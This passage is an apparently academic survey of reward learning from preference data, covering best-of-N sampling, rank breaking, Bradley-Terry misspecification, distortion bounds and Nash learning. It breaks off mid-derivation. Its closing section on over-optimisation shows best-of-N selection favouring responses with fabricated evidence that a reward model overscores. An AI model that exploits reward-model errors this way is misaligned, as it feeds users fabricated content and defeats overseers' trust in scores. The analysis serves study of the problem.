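The learned reward margin of $a$ over $b$ grows roughly in proportion to $N$. It grows faster if the base distribution is more likely to produce a response that is better than $b$ but no better than $a$, a probability that *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* calls the between mass. The growth also depends on where this mass lies in the ranking. A between mass of 10% at the very top adds 0.11 to the margin per extra draw, while the same mass between the 10th and 20th percentiles adds 0.69.

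Larger $N$ also concentrates the winners among the best responses, so judges' choices reveal less about poor ones. The next table shows the effect for the four equally likely responses. The columns on required data show how many comparisons in the whole dataset are enough to guarantee, with 95% probability, that the better of the two responses wins the majority of direct comparisons between them. These numbers come from a Chernoff bound.

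| $N$ | Share of comparisons between the top two | Comparisons required for the top two | Share between the bottom two | Comparisons required for the bottom two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 860 | 8.3% | 270 |
| 4 | 31% | 85 | 2.1% | 280 |
| 8 | 33% | 21 | 0.13% | 2,600 |

Raising $N$ from 2 to 4 has almost no downside, because the wider margin between the bottom two responses makes up for their being compared less often, but at $N=8$ it no longer does. With 100 comparisons, only the larger values of $N$ guarantee the right order for the top pair. With 1,000, $N=2$ guarantees the right order for both the top and bottom pairs, while $N=8$ does not. Maximum likelihood also uses comparisons with the other responses, so it needs fewer comparisons in every case, but the pattern is the same.

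Pukdee and colleagues define connectivity as the smallest ratio, over all pairs of reward functions in the class, of the pair's mean squared disagreement on the training comparisons to that on the test comparisons. When connectivity is low, two reward functions can nearly agree on all the training pairs and still differ widely at test time. Connectivity corresponds to the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix for linear rewards, and to the second-smallest eigenvalue of the comparison graph's Laplacian when each response has its own free reward.

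*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* combines both quantities in an accuracy bound. With high probability, the share of test pairs that the fitted reward model orders correctly is at least

$$\sup_{k>0}\left[\Pr\left(\left|\log\frac{F(a)}{F(b)}\right|\ge k+\frac{M}{N}\right)-\frac{D\cdot\mathrm{Comp}(n)}{N^2k^2\lambda}\right],$$

where $\lambda$ is the connectivity, $M$ and $D$ are constants, and $\mathrm{Comp}(n)$ measures the complexity of the class and falls as the number of comparisons $n$ grows. The first term is the share of test pairs with a margin of at least $Nk$. The second limits how many of them the estimation error can reverse. It follows from Markov's inequality, which bounds the chance of an error larger than $Nk$ by the mean squared error divided by $N^2k^2$.

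The authors conclude that developers should use a large $N$ when labels are scarce and a small one when labels are plentiful. With many labels the error term is already small, so increasing $N$ adds little and the developer can generate fewer responses. The bound does not show that a small $N$ becomes more accurate than a large one as labels increase. For a fixed class of reward functions, the sample size $n$ affects only $\mathrm{Comp}(n)$, which is essentially the same for every $N$. If $N^2\lambda$ rises with $N$, a larger $N$ gives a tighter bound at every sample size.

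That is the case in the four-response example. With a uniform test distribution, the connectivity is 0.72 at $N=2$, 0.56 at $N=4$ and 0.50 at $N=8$, and it can't fall below 0.5. Rejected responses drawn independently still come from the whole base distribution, so every response is still compared with the top one. The paper describes the decline as exponential, but only its lower bound on connectivity shrinks exponentially. Its upper bound includes a term that does not depend on $N$.

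The difficulty at $N=8$ comes mostly from the flat ends of the sigmoid. The worst response beats the best in one of about 59,000 comparisons, and the third-best beats it in one of 232. Both almost always lose, so telling them apart takes many comparisons. Connectivity does not reflect this, because it is calculated as if a comparison with a nearly certain outcome were fully informative. In the accuracy bound, this effect enters through $\mathrm{Comp}(n)$, which contains the reciprocal of the curvature constant and grows exponentially if the class must be wide enough for a larger $N$.

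### Tests on synthetic and real data

The paper's synthetic experiment uses 16 items, a small neural network and independent rejected responses. With few comparisons, larger $N$ gives higher accuracy. With 8,192 or more, $N=2$ is at least as accurate as any larger $N$, and at 131,072 it beats $N=8$ by up to ten percentage points. The model class may explain part of this reversal. The true scores are cosine similarities, which differ by at most 2, while the closed-form target for 16 equally likely responses spans 3.4 at $N=2$ and 21 at $N=8$. If the trained network also outputs cosine similarities, it cannot fit either target, and the mismatch is far worse at $N=8$.

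No such reversal appeared on real data. For prompts from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, the authors generated responses with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, had a public reward model choose among them, and trained a linear layer on frozen features. Larger $N$ improved accuracy when there were few comparisons, but the curves converged as the number of comparisons grew. A run with 2,048 comparisons at $N=16$ was as accurate as one with 8,192 at $N=2$, although the second needed half as many generated responses (16,384 against 32,768). The authors suggest that connectivity matters less here because the test pairs are not uniformly distributed. But the two experiments also built their comparisons differently. In the real data, both responses came from the same set, so there were no reversed comparisons, which are most common at small $N$ in the synthetic data.

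Whether $N=16$ saves labels depends on how people choose. The paper states that finding the best of $N$ takes at most about $\log_2N$ pairwise comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, not the number of matches. With 16 responses, a tournament has four rounds and 15 matches, so the 2,048 sets would require 30,720 human judgements, almost four times the 8,192 that $N=2$ needs for the same accuracy. The advice to use a large $N$ when labels are scarce holds only if a person can pick the best response at a glance, as with images. A developer who runs a tournament can train directly on its matches. Predictable choice holds because later pairings depend only on earlier answers.

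Another experiment changed the base distribution by making responses from one band of reward scores more or less common. A new model was trained each time, with $N=4$ and 512 comparisons per dataset.

- For safety data, more low-scoring responses gave the largest improvement, and more high-scoring ones clearly reduced accuracy. This fits the prediction that mediocre responses help to separate harmful from acceptable ones.
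- For school mathematics, accuracy rose with fewer medium-scoring responses and fell with more high-scoring ones. The original responses already scored about as high as the correct test answers, so "medium" here meant fairly good.
- For general instructions, accuracy rose when responses in the middle and upper part of the range became less common.

All three results are compatible with the between-mass principle. The safety result is the most convincing, because in the second and third cases one has to look at the score distributions to see which change the principle favours.

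Pukdee and colleagues tested margin and connectivity across existing datasets. They trained a linear reward layer on 10,000 pairs from each of four sources and evaluated all four models on the same UltraFeedback test pairs.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity ($\times10^{-4}$) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
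| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margin but beats both safety-focused datasets, which have much lower connectivity to the test pairs. UltraFeedback has the largest margin and the highest accuracy, but it came from the same source as the test set. Four datasets are also too few to establish a general law. In the paper's synthetic experiments, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

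Very easy comparisons can also harm methods that skip the reward model. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) found that a conventional way of constructing pairs for direct preference optimisation fails as the number of samples per prompt grows. The paper tested 21 combinations of reward levels and recommends a rejected response about two standard deviations below the prompt's mean reward. If rewards are normally distributed, the worst of 30 responses is on average about two standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of 400 is about three below.

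### Many pairs from one ranking

Best-of-$N$ data include only one pair from each candidate set, whereas rank breaking splits a ranking of $K$ responses into all $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. If a judge ranks only the top $m$ responses, *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019) gives the number of pairs as $m(2K-m-1)/2$. For example, ranking the top three of nine responses yields 21 pairs.

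The pairs from one ranking contain less information than the same number of independent comparisons. Four responses form six pairs. Six independent labels can come out in 64 ways, but four responses can be ranked in only 24 orders. Nine responses form 36 pairs, and 36 independent labels can come out in about 69 billion ways, compared with 362,880 possible orders.

The information lost can be calculated exactly when the responses are equally good. In a random ranking of $K$ responses, the number of others that a given response beats is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $K-1$. Its variance is $(K^2-1)/12$, compared with $(K-1)/4$ for independent labels. The variance of the estimated rewards grows by the ratio of the two, $(K+1)/3$. The 6 pairs from four responses thus carry as much information as 3.6 independent pairs, and the 36 pairs from nine carry as much as 10.8. If the judge names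 only the best response, the $K-1$ resulting pairs carry as much information as $2(K-1)/K$ independent pairs, which is always less than two.

Splitting a full ranking into pairs recovers the right rewards as the number of rankings grows, because under the Plackett-Luce model each pair on its own follows the Bradley-Terry model with the same rewards. Dependence between pairs affects the variance of the gradient at the true rewards but leaves its mean at zero. Using the likelihood of the full ranking gives more precise estimates, and Zhu and colleagues derive the large-sample variance of both methods. For equally good responses, splitting loses as much precision as discarding about 6% of the rankings at $K=4$ and 12% at $K=9$. In their simulations, with three features and between 10 and 500 rankings, the full ranking likelihood also had lower error as the sample grew, and its advantage was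 larger at $K=9$.

Hajek, Oh and Xu reach a similar conclusion for rankings of randomly assigned items in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (2014). Both maximum likelihood and popular splitting schemes come within a logarithmic factor of the best possible error. However, the ranking likelihood assumes that the Plackett-Luce model holds for the whole order, and people may not rank long lists that carefully. Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation to ask people to rank no more than seven options at a time, fewer than the nine that some InstructGPT contractors ranked.

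*Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) points out that extracting every pair from a partial ordering and weighting the pairs equally can leave an error that no amount of data removes. Whether a pair is visible can depend on how the judge ranked it, as when only the first and last of three items are kept. Consistent methods first identify separators, items that divide the others into those ranked above and those ranked below, and build the comparisons around them.

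In 2022, the InstructGPT team addressed overfitting by keeping each prompt's pairs in one training step, but this left the labels within a ranking as dependent as before. A developer who estimates standard errors by resampling should therefore resample whole prompts. Resampling individual pairs from rankings of nine equally good responses would make the standard errors too small by a factor of about 1.8.

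## When no single reward function fits the answers

Most of the guarantees so far assume that one reward function determines how often each response wins. Judges who disagree usually break this assumption, even if each one is consistent. Suppose 60% of judges rank three responses A, B, C, 15% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, B, A. If a randomly chosen judge labels each comparison, A beats B and C 60% of the time each, and B beats C 75% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of A over B, B over C and C over A would multiply to 1. Here they multiply to $1.5\times3\times\tfrac23=3$, so no reward function reproduces all three win rates.

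When a true reward function exists, the choice of pairs and how often each is compared affect only how precisely the data determine it. When the model is misspecified, so that no reward function fits the answers, the reward function that maximum likelihood approaches also depends on these frequencies, even with unlimited data.

### The closest fit depends on which pairs judges see

Take a pair that $a$ truly wins with probability $\omega$, and a reward model that predicts $q$. The expected log loss on this pair splits into two parts:

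$$-\omega\ln q-(1-\omega)\ln(1-q)=H(\omega)+\mathrm{KL}(\omega\,\|\,q).$$

The entropy $H(\omega)$ is the loss of a perfect forecaster, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence is again the excess loss. Pukdee and colleagues average this over all comparisons and obtain

$$L(r)=C+Z\;\mathbb E_{(x,\{a,b\})}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\omega(a\succ b\mid x)\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(x,a)-r(x,b))\big)\Big],$$

where the expectation runs over the comparison distribution. Neither $C$ nor $Z$ depends on the reward function. Maximum likelihood is therefore a projection: it finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true win rates, and each pair's error counts in proportion to how often judges see that pair.

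If some reward function matches every win rate, it makes all the divergences zero, whatever the weights. Otherwise, fitting one pair better means fitting another worse, and the weights determine the trade-off. The next table shows the fitted win rates for the three responses, first with all pairs equally common and then with an exact duplicate of C added to the set.

| Pair | True win rate | Fitted, three responses | Fitted, with a duplicate of C |
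|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 51.7% | 47.3% |
| A over C | 60% | 68.3% | 66.3% |
| B over C | 75% | 66.7% | 68.7% |

In the first fit, A's reward is 0.07 higher than B's. In the second, B's reward is 0.11 higher than A's, although the judges' preferences have not changed and A still wins 60% of direct comparisons with B. The misfit is hard to detect from the training loss because, with three responses, it adds only 0.015 nats per comparison to an unavoidable 0.636.

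### Maximum likelihood ranks responses by average win rate

The reason for the reversal becomes clear when we set the derivative of the loss to zero. Let $\nu(x,y)$ be the share of comparisons between responses $x$ and $y$ to the same prompt. For every response $x$, the fitted rewards satisfy

$$\sum_{y\ne x}\nu(x,y)\,\sigma(r(x)-r(y))=\sum_{y\ne x}\nu(x,y)\,p(x\succ y).$$

The fit thus reproduces how often each response wins overall, but not whom it beats. Now suppose both responses in a pair are independent draws from a base distribution $\mu$. After dividing by $\mu(x)$ and counting a response against itself as half a win, we get

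$$\sum_y\mu(y)\,\sigma(r(x)-r(y))=\sum_y\mu(y)\,p(x\succ y).$$

The left side is the same increasing function of $r(x)$ for every response, so the rewards must rank the responses in the same order as the average win rates on the right. This average, here taken over opponents drawn from $\mu$, is called the Borda score in work on adversarial dueling bandits and the Borda count in voting theory. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell pointed out the connection between the rewards and the Borda count in 2023. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, extend it to a full system of equations for maximum likelihood with a penalty on large rewards.

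In the example with three responses, A wins 60% of its comparisons on average and B wins 57.5%, the mean of 40% against A and 75% against C. The duplicate of C adds a second comparison that B wins 75% of the time, which raises B's average to 63.3% while A's stays at 60%. More generally, B has the higher average whenever the base distribution produces C more than 40% of the time.

When no single reward function fits the answers, an interested party can change the ranking by adding honestly labelled comparisons. Suppose judges have labelled each of the three pairs 1,000 times, and A ranks first with B second. Someone who wants B to rank first can reverse that order by adding about 340 comparisons of A with C and 340 of B with C, labelled by the same judges. If the Bradley-Terry model were correct, a semi-random adversary's extra comparisons could only make large-sample estimates more precise.

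During online training, the same effect changes which response the reward model ranks highest. If the initial model writes C half the time, a reward model fitted to its responses ranks B highest. Once training has reduced C to 20% of responses, a reward model fitted only to the new data ranks A highest. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) credits Munos and colleagues with a related result, that when preferences form cycles, the policy that maximises the fitted reward depends on sampling biases in the training set.

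### Near-duplicates and how to weight them

A language model rarely writes the same response twice, but it often writes near-duplicates. Procaccia and colleagues describe each response by a vector, such as a text embedding, and assume that a small change in the vector changes every judge's reward only slightly. An algorithm is robust to approximate clones if, for every set of responses and every tolerance $\delta>0$, there is a distance $\epsilon>0$ such that adding a response within $\epsilon$ of an existing one changes no learned reward by more than $\delta$, and the two near-duplicates receive rewards within $\delta$ of each other. The definition assumes that the observed win rates equal the true ones, because with less data a second copy can provide useful information.

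Regularised maximum likelihood fails this test even for exact copies. The paper's counterexample has three types of judge, making up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population, each with its own Bradley-Terry model. Response $a$ beats $b$ 64% of the time, $b$ beats $c$ 64% of the time, and $c$ beats $a$ 55% of the time. The Borda counts are 1.59 for $a$, 1.50 for $b$ and 1.41 for $c$. Adding a copy of $c$ puts $b$ ahead of $a$, by 2.14 to 2.04. These win rates form a cycle, but the example with A, B and C shows that a reversal can happen without one.

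A developer can merge exact copies before training. For near-duplicates, Procaccia and colleagues give each response a weight $w(x)$ equal to the share of all possible responses that lie closer to it than to any other response in the data. They then minimise

$$-\sum_{x,y}w(x)\,w(y)\,p(x\succ y)\log\sigma(r(x)-r(y))+\frac\lambda2\sum_xw(x)\,r(x)^2 .$$

When a near-duplicate is added, it takes most of its weight from the response it resembles, so the rest of the data keep roughly the same influence. The paper proves that this weighted estimator is robust to approximate clones, with rewards changing by an amount of order $\sqrt\epsilon$. The estimator ranks responses by their average win rate, with each opponent counted according to its weight.

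The guarantee limits how much rewards change, but the ranking of responses can still change. In the paper's example, the possible responses fill a unit square, and the data contain the corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), here called A, B and C, with weights 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a response at (0.9, 1), a near-duplicate of C, raises the combined weight of the two to 0.42. This crosses the 40% threshold, and B again overtakes A. With a negligible penalty $\lambda$, the reward gap between A and B moves only from 0.026 to −0.021, but a policy that always picks the top response would switch completely.

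The weights also replace one arbitrary choice with another. They depend on volume in an embedding space, which has no obvious connection to what users ask for or what a deployed model will write. Setting the boundaries of that space differently changes the weights and possibly the winner.

In a case study, Procaccia and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance. The same model played three types of judge, with the same 40/30/30 proportions and pattern of likes and dislikes as in the counterexample. One dataset contained 1,000 comparisons among the three topics. A second dataset of the same size added descriptions focused on restaurants, which are close to those about food. With standard maximum likelihood, adding the restaurant descriptions changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art. The weighted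 version gave about the same rewards on both datasets, and romance stayed on top in a check with a different definition of the space. Each reported result was an average over 20 small neural networks.

This shows that the effect still occurs when almost every response is new text and the judges don't follow an exact formula. It doesn't show how often the problem arises, because the population was built to produce it. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" might not divide so neatly into topics.

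### What disagreement costs in average utility

The example so far shows that the fitted reward is unstable, but not that either winner is worse for users. Judging that requires knowing how strongly people prefer one response to another, which pairwise labels may not show. Suppose $b$ beats $a$ in two thirds of comparisons. Every judge may value $b$ more by 0.69, or half may value $b$ more by 10 while the other half value $a$ more by 0.69. The win rate is the same in both populations, but the average difference is 0.69 in the first and 4.65 in the second. Procaccia and colleagues use pairs of populations like these to prove that every algorithm's error in the average reward can be arbitrarily large, even with infinite data.

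The result depends on judges whose preferences can be arbitrarily strong. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, limit each user's utility for a response to between 0 and 1. A user prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x)-u(y)))$, where $\beta$ now measures how sharply choices respond to utility. Each user follows a Bradley-Terry model, but the population generally doesn't because users have different utilities.

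Distortion is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the trained policy. Gölz and colleagues study its worst case over all populations as the number of comparisons goes to infinity. A distortion of 2 means users may get only half the utility they could have had.

No method can avoid distortion entirely. At $\beta=4.6$, a user picks the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time. Suppose 19% of users get utility 1 from response $a$ and 0 from every other response, while the remaining 81% get 0 from $a$ and 0.1 from every other response. Users then split almost exactly 50–50 on every pair, so no method can identify $a$ from the labels, even though its average utility is 0.19, compared with 0.08 for the others. The minority's preference is ten times as strong, but because the sigmoid flattens out, each minority user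 shifts the win rates only about four times as much as each majority user.

With many responses and one comparison per user, the worst-case distortion of every method is at least

$$D_\beta=\frac\beta2\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

or 2.34 at $\beta=4.6$. The upper bounds come from drawing two straight lines around the sigmoid. One has slope 1/4, the sigmoid's slope at zero. The other has the average slope between 0 and $\beta$. Their ratio is $D_\beta$, and these lines convert statements about win rates into statements about average utility.

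| Setting | Reward-based training | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs, no limit on the policy | Between about $\beta$ and $D_\beta^2$ | $D_\beta$ |
| Policy must stay close to a reference policy | At least exponential in $\beta$ | $D_\beta$ |
| Correlated pairs | No finite bound | $D_\beta$ |

The lower bound in the first row applies for large $\beta$. The table covers both conventional RLHF and direct preference optimisation, which are equivalent in this setting. With independent pairs and no restriction on the policy, training selects the response with the highest average win rate. The proof for that case uses the straight lines twice, once for the chosen response and once for the best one, so the bound is $D_\beta^2$, which is about 5.5 at $\beta=4.6$.

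### When comparisons and policy cover different responses

A KL limit makes the problem worse, because the policy may have to choose between responses whose fitted rewards are wrong. Again let $\beta=4.6$. Suppose 4% of users get utility 1 from $b$ and nothing from $a$ or $c$. The other 96% get 1 from $c$, 0.22 from $a$ and nothing from $b$. Judges see $c$ 150 times as often as they see $a$ or $b$.

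Both $a$ and $b$ nearly always lose to $c$, but $b$ does slightly better because a minority strongly favors it. Since almost all comparisons involving $a$ or $b$ are against $c$, maximum likelihood gives $b$ the higher reward, even though $a$ wins 70% of its direct comparisons with $b$. If the reference policy practically never writes $c$, the KL limit prevents the trained policy from writing it often. The trained policy then mostly writes $b$, with an average utility of 0.04, although writing $a$ would have achieved 0.21.

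The loss in this example is a factor of about 5. At $\beta=10$, the same construction can reach a factor of about 640, because a much smaller minority is enough to put $b$ ahead. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion grows exponentially in $\beta$.

The construction requires the comparison data and the reference policy to emphasise different responses. This can happen when a developer reuses comparisons from an older or stronger model. If both come from the same distribution, the only known lower bound is the order-$\beta$ bound from the unrestricted case, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be.

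### When the two responses are not independent draws

The Borda link depends on every response being compared against the same mix of opponents. If the choice of one response in a pair affects the choice of the other, a response can earn a high reward by narrowly beating a carefully selected opponent. Gölz and colleagues use this to prove that, for every $\beta$, distortion can exceed any bound.

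The proof builds a sequence of responses for three equally large groups of users. The first response gives every group a utility of 1/3. Each subsequent response takes away all the utility of the group that liked the previous response best, and adds slightly less than half of that amount to the utility of each of the other two. Because the sigmoid flattens out, the two small gains raise the win rate by more than the one large loss lowers it, so the new response beats its predecessor even though average utility falls.

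At $\beta=5$, the second response gives the groups utilities of 0, 0.488 and 0.488. Its average of 0.325 is slightly below the first response's 0.333, but it wins 50.9% of comparisons between the two. The average falls to 0.17 by the tenth response and converges to zero as the sequence continues.

Suppose nearly all comparisons are between neighbours in this sequence. The last response is then rarely compared with anything but its predecessor, so the first-order condition makes its fitted win rate match the true one almost exactly, which puts its reward above its predecessor's. The same argument then applies to the predecessor, and so on back through the sequence. The fitted rewards therefore rise at every step while average utility falls, and a policy that maximises reward picks the response with the lowest average utility.

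A low training loss does not guarantee low distortion here. The reward model fits nearly every comparison almost perfectly, because rewards along a chain can match any win rates between neighbours. The misspecification would show up only in comparisons between distant responses, which are too rare to affect the loss much. If judges saw independent pairs instead, the distortion could not exceed 6.4 at $\beta=5$.

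However, the distortion grows slowly with the number of responses. The same construction needs about 220 responses to reach a distortion of 10 and about 22,000 to reach 100. Many of the win rates in the chain are within one or two percentage points of 50%, so ordinary label noise would disrupt the pattern unless each link had thousands of comparisons. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it isn't evidence that a typical dataset contains such a chain.

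Gölz and colleagues see a possible practical case in Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between anonymous responses from two language models. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, ranks the language models by their scores, and shows new and highly ranked ones more often. Gölz and colleagues call this adaptive sampling concerning because, for some correlated pair distributions, the top-ranked model could be worse for the average user than another model by an arbitrarily large factor. They do not show that Arena's actual distribution has this effect, and they leave the question to future work.

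### Why Nash learning keeps its bound

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimates the win rate for each pair of responses instead of summarising the labels as one reward per response. It then looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats more than half the time. Formally, this policy is an equilibrium strategy in a game where two players each choose a policy and the player whose response the judge prefers wins.

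The bound follows in a few lines. The game is symmetric, so an equilibrium policy $\pi$ wins at least half of its comparisons against every permitted opponent. One such opponent is the policy $\pi^\star$ with the highest average utility $U$. If we replace the win rate between them with its straight-line upper bound, we get

$$0\le\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi,\;b\sim\pi^\star}\big[p(a\succ b)-\tfrac12\big]\le\beta\big(\tfrac14U(\pi)-\ell_\beta\,U(\pi^\star)\big),\qquad \ell_\beta=\frac{\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12}{\beta}.$$

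Rearranging gives $U(\pi^\star)/U(\pi)\le 1/(4\ell_\beta)=D_\beta$, which matches the lower bound for all methods.

The comparison distribution doesn't appear in this argument. Each win rate is a separate quantity, so extra comparisons of one pair make its estimate more precise without affecting the others. The proof only requires that every pair comes up sometimes. In the example with A, B and C, Nash learning always picks A because A beats both alternatives, and adding copies of C doesn't change this. With a KL penalty, the bound still holds relative to policies that are no further from the reference policy than the trained one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) also presents this result.

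One drawback is the amount of data needed. A thousand responses have 999 free reward differences but 499,500 pairwise win rates. The error in Gölz and colleagues' finite-sample bound depends on the probability of the rarest response. If that probability is 1 in 1,000 and $\beta=4.6$, the bound requires about 120 million comparisons, ignoring constants, to reduce the error in average utility to 0.1. Nobody collects that many for one prompt, so a neural network has to predict the win rates of pairs that judges haven't compared. If the network can't represent all the win rates, its errors again depend on which pairs are common in the training data, and the guarantee no longer applies as stated.

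Nash learning also gives up a fixed score for each response, so a developer can only judge a response by how it would fare against another. If no response beats every other by majority, the equilibrium has to randomise, and users who ask the same question can get different answers by design. For the cyclic win rates in the counterexample of Procaccia and colleagues, the equilibrium gives $a$ and $c$ 42% of the time each and $b$ 15%.

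Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, regard this randomness as an advantage because it preserves minority preferences. They prove that some reward function gives the majority's favourite in every pair a higher reward if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle, known as a Condorcet cycle. They also show that such cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows, if the judges' rankings follow a probabilistic model that includes completely random rankings as a special case. The absence of cycles is a weaker condition than the Bradley-Terry model. The preferences over A, B and C have no cycle, so rewards of 2, 1 and 0 would match all three majority preferences. But maximum likelihood still puts B first once C is common enough.

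The response that a majority prefers can also have lower average utility. Suppose the 60% who rank A first value it at 1 and B at 0.9, while everyone else values A at 0 and B at 0.9 or more. B's average utility is about 0.92 and A's is 0.60, but Nash learning still chooses A. Adding the duplicate of C to reward-based training would have helped these users, though only by accident. Nash learning prevents such accidents from affecting the outcome, but it also ignores the indirect evidence about strength of preference that comparisons with a third response can provide.

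A policy can also perform well on average but poorly for some users. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) therefore examines whether a single policy can achieve the optimal bound for many overlapping groups at once. The paper notes that learning a separate policy for each combination of $K$ groups could mean solving up to $2^K$ learning problems.

### How far real preferences depart from the model

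These theorems concern the worst-case population and, for reward-based training, often the worst-case comparison distribution. In practice, judges may agree well enough for the Bradley-Terry model to be nearly correct. The gap between the bounds also depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 4.6$, the bounds are 2.34 and 5.5, a noticeable but not catastrophic difference, and Gölz and colleagues call 2.34 a reasonable worst-case guarantee.

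Most of the available measurements come from Chatbot Arena. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds that Luce's axiom fails for similar models. This axiom, which the Bradley-Terry model assumes, is that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. The paper finds no sign that heavy sampling around a model's launch explains this. The failure may occur because voters differ in how much they value attributes that related models share, but the vote data aren't enough to distinguish this from an effect of similarity within a single vote.

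The same paper tried models that can represent cyclic preferences, and these predicted new votes hardly any better. This gives less reason to worry about cycles on a leaderboard, but no less reason to worry about near-duplicates, since the ranking of A and B can reverse without a cycle. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) does report three early chatbots in Arena data whose win rates violate even the weakest form of transitivity. It gives examples but no rate for such violations, and one model in the same data beats all the others.

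How Arena pairs models could matter more than cycles. By September 2024, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), the site had collected almost 1.4 million votes on 129 models. Users had compared only 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs, so the fit gave no weight to more than half of the possible pairs. About 20% of the votes were ties, which the basic Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines how violations of the Bradley-Terry assumptions affect the reliability of Arena's rankings.

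Language models that act as judges may be less consistent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significantly more intransitivity than sampling noise can explain for every combination of model and dataset it tested, even after controlling for the order and labelling of the options. In one example, a model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Such dilemmas differ greatly from ordinary judgements of response quality, so we can't infer from this result how large the effect would be in a preference dataset.

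*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) comes closer to measuring how the choice of pairs affects a ranking. It ranked 20 language models with a model as judge, once by comparing each with a fixed baseline and once by comparing them all with each other. With a correction for response length, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena was 95.0% for the baseline method and 96.4% for the full tournament, compared with 81.4% and 85.4% without the correction. The choice of pairs therefore affected the ranking, but less than the judge's preference for certain lengths did.

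These figures describe language models, averaged over many prompts. A reward model has to rank responses to a single prompt, where disagreement may be larger or smaller. To detect that disagreement, a developer needs several judges and a closed loop of comparisons. With 1,000 labels on each pair of A, B and C, the logarithm of the product of the three odds around the loop would be about 1.10, with a standard error of 0.12, whereas the Bradley-Terry model predicts zero. A dataset with one pair per prompt contains no such loop. One judge's ranking of several responses doesn't help either, because it can't show disagreement between judges.

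Developers can check whether one reward function in the class explains the data by fitting the reward model twice, with different weights on the comparisons that are chosen without looking at the labels. If one does, the two fits should agree on well-covered pairs, up to sampling error and any effects of the training procedure. If the fits rank many responses differently despite plenty of data, the ranking depends on the comparison distribution, and the developer has to decide which distribution to use.

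## From an accurate reward model to a good policy

Even if one reward function explains all the answers, a reward model that is accurate on average can still produce a bad policy, because training searches for responses with high scores. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overestimates it, and a harder search finds more overestimated responses. This is called over-optimisation. Zhu and colleagues cite an early example from 2022, in which Gao and colleagues observed the true reward rise and then fall as policy optimisation continued.

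### How best-of-N finds the errors

Developers also use best-of-$N$ to choose outputs. The output is one of $N$ draws from the base distribution $\mu$, so the probability of choosing a given response is at most $N$ times its probability under $\mu$.

Let $e(a)=\hat r(a)-r(a)$ be the error of the reward model on response $a$, after fixing the arbitrary constant for the prompt, and let $\epsilon$ be the root-mean-square error under $\mu$. For any policy $\pi$, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

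$$\mathbb E_\pi[e]=\mathbb E_\mu\Big[\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}\,e(a)\Big]\le\epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb E_\mu\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}\Big)^2\Big]}\le\epsilon\sqrt{C_\pi},\qquad C_\pi=\max_a\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)} .$$

For best-of-64, $C_\pi$ is at most 64, so an error of 0.1 under the base distribution can become an average overestimate of up to 0.8 in the output. Without ties, the expectation under the root in the middle expression is exactly $N^2/(2N-1)$, which lowers the limit to 0.57.

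Errors of this size are possible. Suppose one base response in 64 contains fabricated evidence. These responses have a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives them 0.8, the highest score. The other responses have true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 0.8, and the reward model scores them perfectly. The root-mean-square error is exactly 0.1, and the reward model orders 97% of random pairs correctly.

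| $N$ | Average score of the output | Average true reward | Overestimate | Limit $\epsilon\sqrt N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| 16 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 64 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 256 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 1.60 |

The score keeps rising as $N$ grows, but the true reward peaks at $N=7$ or 8 and then falls almost to zero. At $N=256$ the output nearly always contains fabricated evidence. A developer can't find the peak from the scores alone and needs new labels on the selected outputs.

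### One policy or all policies

To turn the inequality into a bound on decision regret, let $J(\pi)$ be the average true reward of a policy and $\hat J(\pi)$ its average score. Let $\hat\pi$ be the permitted policy with the highest average score and $\pi^\star$ the policy it should match. Then

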